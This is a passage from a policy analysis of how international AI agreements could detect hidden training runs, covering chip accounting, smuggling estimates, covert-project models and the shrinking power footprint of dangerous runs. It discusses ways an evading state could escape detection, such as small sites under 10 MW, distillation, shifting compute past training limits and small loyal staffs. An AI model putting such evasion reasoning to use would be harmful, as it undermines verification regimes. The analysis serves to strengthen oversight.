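Combining methods also affects false alarms. In a search of a million buildings where two methods each wrongly flag 1 percent, investigating every flag would mean checking almost 20,000 buildings that have no cluster. Investigating only buildings flagged by both methods would reduce that number to about 100 if the errors were independent. They are unlikely to be, since some buildings could mislead both methods. A cold-storage warehouse, for example, has both heavy cooling and a steady electrical load. Requiring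 both flags would also miss many real sites. In the first example, photographs and electricity records would both flag only 42 percent of them.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agreements in general. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices that inspectors attach to monitor data traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

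Inspectors can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, so for hidden sites the last three layers matter most. All three depend largely on people, and they could easily fail together. Baker and colleagues say the success of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those accomplices can lie. A small, well-screened staff would weaken both. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect smaller facilities to leave fewer traces because they employ fewer people.

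### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting sets a second limit on the size of a hidden training run, however many sites the project uses. Investigators estimate how many chips manufacturers have made and subtract the ones they can trace. A secret project can't use more chips than remain.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain untraced after further work, and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

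That is a loose bound. A million H100s could complete 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest proposed ban threshold. They would draw about 1,900 MW, more than Colossus 2 does, so a single site holding them all would be very conspicuous. The physical floor of 10 MW is a far stricter limit for a single site. The chip count becomes useful when a project has many sites.

The lower the compute limit, the more complete the chip count must be. In 16-bit arithmetic, a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 80,000 H100s, or 0.4 percent of the total. A year-long run of 10^25 FLOP takes 800, and one at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes 80, or about one chip in 250,000. Investigators currently can't name the owners of 22 percent of the total.

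Knowing an owner is also different from knowing a location, and a known owner could be the one breaking the agreement.

#### What smuggling does to the count

Chip smuggling shows how large the errors can be. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median was 660,000, or roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

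The 3 percent figure implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, so the 20.2 million "chips" in the other count are probably also H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips may differ.

The width of the range matters more than its midpoint because the high and low estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 16 times what a year-long 10^27 FLOP run needs. There is no sign that a single project holds these chips, but an agreement that began today would start with that uncertainty in its records.

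Trade and procurement records can document individual cases but do little to narrow estimates of the total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

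Even those 440 chips, if they were H100s in one cluster, would reach the draft treaty's strict limit in a little over two months while drawing 0.8 MW.

### Estimates of what a cheating state could divert

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the size of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, an agreement called Plan A between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect.

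In the model, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes a passage in which the group gives an 80 percent chance that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

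That median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is more than 7 percent of today's stock, but it would be 0.75 percent of the stock at the start of 2029, which the scenario assumes will have grown to about 200 million. Applying the same percentages to the current count of 20.2 million gives 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. That many H100s would draw between 38 and 540 MW and could complete between 2.5 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year.

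The estimate is about acquiring chips, and one of the group's members points out that it doesn't yet account for detection afterward. That omission matters because 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,500 MW on GB200s, and a search for large sites could greatly reduce how many of the chips the project could use. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

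*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander treats the remaining 1.5 percent as the most that either side could hide. That figure is close to the top of the model's 80 percent range, so the model seems to imply a roughly one-in-ten chance that the hidden share would be larger.

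Alexander reports the group's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because progress depends heavily on compute and everyone else would have far more of it. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop the secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that the agreement forbids. Someone replies that algorithms do spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, which is why the plan lets legal projects advance mainly by using more chips. The group's estimate therefore depends on secret researchers not finding much more efficient methods by themselves.

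In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the accounting would work. He notes that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, and that it allows about three years to get from immature prototypes to near-total accounting. By the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet. The objection carries weight because even one percent of today's stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 run in five months.

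A hidden 1 percent of compute also matters more when the agreement puts tighter limits on everyone else. Under Plan A, the legal projects would keep using a hundred times as much compute. Under the draft treaty, no legal training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP, and the owner of those 200,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in under four hours.

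## How fast is the footprint of a dangerous training run shrinking?

A training run that needs 60 MW today may need less than 10 MW in a year or so. Chips do more work per watt with each generation, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Both changes shrink runs toward sizes that outsiders can't detect.

The quantity to follow is the power needed to reach a fixed capability in a fixed time:

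power = training compute needed ÷ (useful FLOP per joule × duration)

The power needed for a dangerous training run falls each year by a factor equal to the gain in chip efficiency times the gain from algorithmic progress. If chips become 1.3 times as efficient and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3, the yearly factor is 3.9. A 60 MW run would then need about 15 MW after one year and 4 MW after two. Researchers have measured the chip gain fairly well, but their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2 to 60 times a year.

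### Chips improve by about 1.3 times a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years, improving by a factor of 1.26 a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) looked only at the leading chips, which improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, doubling in efficiency every two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, and attributes almost all of the gain to better chips. A factor of 1.3 a year is a reasonable summary.

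Nvidia's recent chips fit this trend only in some number formats. The company began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and Vera Rubin in August 2026. Based on the chips' power ratings, the power needed for the same run fell over that period by a factor of 3.6 in 8-bit arithmetic (1.4 a year), but only by 1.6 in 16-bit arithmetic (1.1 a year). A developer who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit would have cut the power needed by a factor of 7, but the switch can be made only once.

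### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict two standard sets of text, then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

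The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by the original paper's lead author, relays an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

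A second approach uses tests of what models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

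The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute raises capability only slightly, better methods must explain more of the progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The three families contain only twelve models, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, measured a slightly different trend. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several score levels on a widely used index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for the least training compute. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author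 trusts most falls by a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

Individual lines range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000. The steepest starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much. The line is so steep because Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. But removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average only to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so these two models don't explain most of the result.

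A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raises a more serious objection. Newer developers may tune their models to the tests, and newer models often reason for longer before answering, which improves scores by using more compute after training. Both effects would make training look more efficient than it is. The author, Aaron Scher, estimates overall progress at 20× per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

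In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model that had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher also predicted that someone would match it within a year using about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For a 90-day run on H100s, that would reduce the power needed from 2.3 MW to 0.12 MW. The year is up, but nobody seems to have published a check of the prediction.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
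|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Informed guess, all training | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI, median | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2–30,000 across score levels |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57 times | The same |

More recent work hasn't settled the question. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares progress in training with the falling price of using finished models. For a fixed capability, that price has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but much of the drop reflects cheaper hardware, pricing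 decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. After removing the effect of hardware, the paper puts the algorithmic part close to the pretraining rate of about 3 times a year.

Someone trying to evade a limit can copy what others have already done, so the relevant kind of progress is catching up. A factor of 3 is therefore probably too low, since it leaves out everything after pretraining. A factor of 60 depends too much on a few steep trend lines. A middle range of 6 to 16 seems most reasonable, though the data behind it are poor.

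### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little models seem to have changed. Epoch AI points out that this rate would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs. Better training data probably explain much of the gain. Another explanation is that some improvements become more valuable as runs get larger.

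In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at small scale. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

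They extended that trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

"Small" in these experiments means something like 10^16 FLOP, so the results don't imply that small secret projects benefit little from algorithmic progress. Even the 10^24 FLOP reference run is far above the level at which Gundlach and colleagues find the full gain, so a hidden run of that size would benefit from both changes.

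The finding matters more for how quickly new methods appear. If some improvements look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run, a ban on large runs would make them harder to find. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish advances that need a lot of compute from those that help at any scale, and ask whether progress could continue under limits on hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under such limits, so a ban would probably slow the footprint's shrinkage rather than stop it.

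The evidence for scale-dependence is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate at least 10,000-fold beyond the largest runs they trained. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### When a run drops below 10 MW

The time until a run falls below a detection floor is:

t = ln(starting power ÷ floor) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

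The table uses the 10 MW floor for satellite photographs and a chip gain of 1.3. On H100s, the starting points of 60 and 600 MW correspond to 90-day runs of about 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Combined yearly factor | From 60 MW to 10 MW | From 600 MW to 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 times | 7.8 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
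| 10 times | 13 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 times | 21 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 78 | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |

Making the starting run ten times larger adds only 0.5 to 2.4 years. Lowering the detection floor from 10 MW to 1 MW would also add 1.7 years at an algorithmic gain of 3, but only about six months at a gain of 60.

Controls on new chips would slow the shrinkage only modestly. An evader limited to old H100s would gain nothing from better chips, but if algorithms improved threefold a year, the power needed for the 600 MW run would fall to 10 MW in 3.7 years instead of 3.0. A year-long run, which needs a quarter of the power, would reach 10 MW about a year sooner at the same rate.

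Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on the table's figure of 3.9 times a year. GPT-4's cluster probably drew about 30 MW for 90 days or a little longer. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and does better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Spread over 90 days, its training would have needed 2.5 MW. The power needed thus fell twelvefold, or by a factor of about 4.1 a year. The true rate for matching GPT-4 was probably higher, because DeepSeek-V3 is the better model. However, the comparison relies on an unconfirmed chip count for GPT-4, and DeepSeek is among the more efficient developers.

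The formula assumes steady progress, but large improvements tend to arrive in jumps. A predicted crossing time of 1.3 years could turn out to be six months or three years, even if the long-run average rate is correct.

### The leaders keep getting bigger

The power needed for a fixed capability is falling, but the largest sites keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record IT power of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The training compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW by June 2030 if the trends from 2019 to 2025 continue. Anyone who pushes the limits of AI capability with sites this large will remain easy to find.

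Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why both trends can continue together. Better efficiency lets more people afford a given capability, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Efficiency also lets everyone get more capability from the same budget, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they usually reach a new capability first, and smaller groups follow as the cost falls.

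This order of events helps a detection system. If a dangerous capability first appears in a 600 MW run at a known company, governments would have roughly one to three years, as the table shows, to lower the legal limit or prepare defenses before someone could reproduce it at a 10 MW site. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders' more capable models could help with the defenses, for example by detecting cyberattacks, but they warn that some technologies favor the attacker. A model does not have to be the best available to help design a toxin.

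One weak point in the argument is its assumption that more compute keeps bringing useful improvements. If progress reaches a ceiling, the leaders stop pulling ahead and everyone else catches up. MIT IDE (2026), a brief on "meek" models trained on modest budgets, predicts something like this because each additional dollar of compute improves performance less than the one before. On that view, a 10 MW site could eventually produce models almost as capable as those from the largest campuses, and the size of the leaders' sites would be a poor guide to who had dangerous systems.

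A strict agreement could also remove the early warning. If legal runs were capped as low as in the draft treaty, no visible leader would discover a new capability first, and a hidden project might be the first to reach it. With no model to copy, that project would have to make the necessary advances itself, which should slow it down considerably.

### Methods an evader may not have

The crossing times are for an evader with access to the best methods, but developers keep many of those methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. Improvements shared across the field reduced this compute by a factor of only 7.5 over the period the paper covers.

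At the extreme, an evader with methods 61 times less efficient than the best would need about 370 MW to match what the best developer could do with 6 MW. At a combined improvement of 3.9 times a year, closing that gap would take about three years. Few evaders would start so far behind, because DeepSeek has described its methods in detail and anyone can download its models. A government could also recruit researchers or steal the methods it lacks.

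An evader who had to rediscover algorithmic improvements would need compute for experiments. These could use more compute in total than the final run, though developers rarely publish the split. Small experiments aren't always enough, and Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. If experiments took as much compute as the final run, a project on a 10 MW site would need 180 days instead of 90, giving searchers twice as long to find it.

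### What counts as one run

To apply a limit on training compute, someone must be able to say where a run begins and ends. That was easier when pretraining used nearly all of the compute. Developers now often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this work is generating attempts, which looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Separate groups of chips can generate them with much less communication than pretraining needs.

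This later work can greatly improve a model. According to Epoch AI, the shift to early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, raised scores on some science and math tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. Part of that gain comes from extra computation each time the model answers a question. An evader could therefore do less training and use more compute afterward, when a limit on training would no longer apply.

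Distillation also complicates the count, because a small model trained on a large model's answers needs far less compute than it would have needed alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute that model used. If that ratio held for a modern 60 MW run, which is doubtful, the smaller model would need 1.8 MW.

Compute counts for a distilled model usually cover only the smaller model's training, so some measured algorithmic progress is really compute that someone else spent on the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled for this reason, while Scher kept them in because an evader would use whatever models were available. Scher's choice makes more sense for detection, because a hidden project that can download the teacher doesn't have to power the teacher's training.

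The draft treaty partly allows for this by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. But a 90-day run of that size on H100s needs only about 60 kW.

### Nobody knows which runs are dangerous

The crossing time also depends on the starting power, which depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. The proposed bans set thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold range equals five years of shrinkage at a yearly factor of 3.9, so disagreement about what is dangerous can matter as much as disagreement about the speed of progress.

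A model's abilities are hard to predict before training, and the answer also depends on the danger in question. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A single H100 could do that much computation in about three days. Similar models might help someone develop a biological weapon, and a search for data centers would not find the computer that trained them.

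*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds as training methods improve. To keep blocking the same capability, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or to 2.8 × 10^25 if they became 6 times as efficient. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer GPU might be enough to reach that capability, and controls on compute would no longer work. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions such as bans on some research could slow the decline in required compute.

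Governments may also learn too late that a limit is too high. Developers don't always find a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it, and the power needed to repeat the training keeps falling until someone does. If testers took a year to recognize the danger in a model from a 60 MW run, repeating that run would by then need about 15 MW at an algorithmic gain of 3, or 8 MW at a gain of 6.
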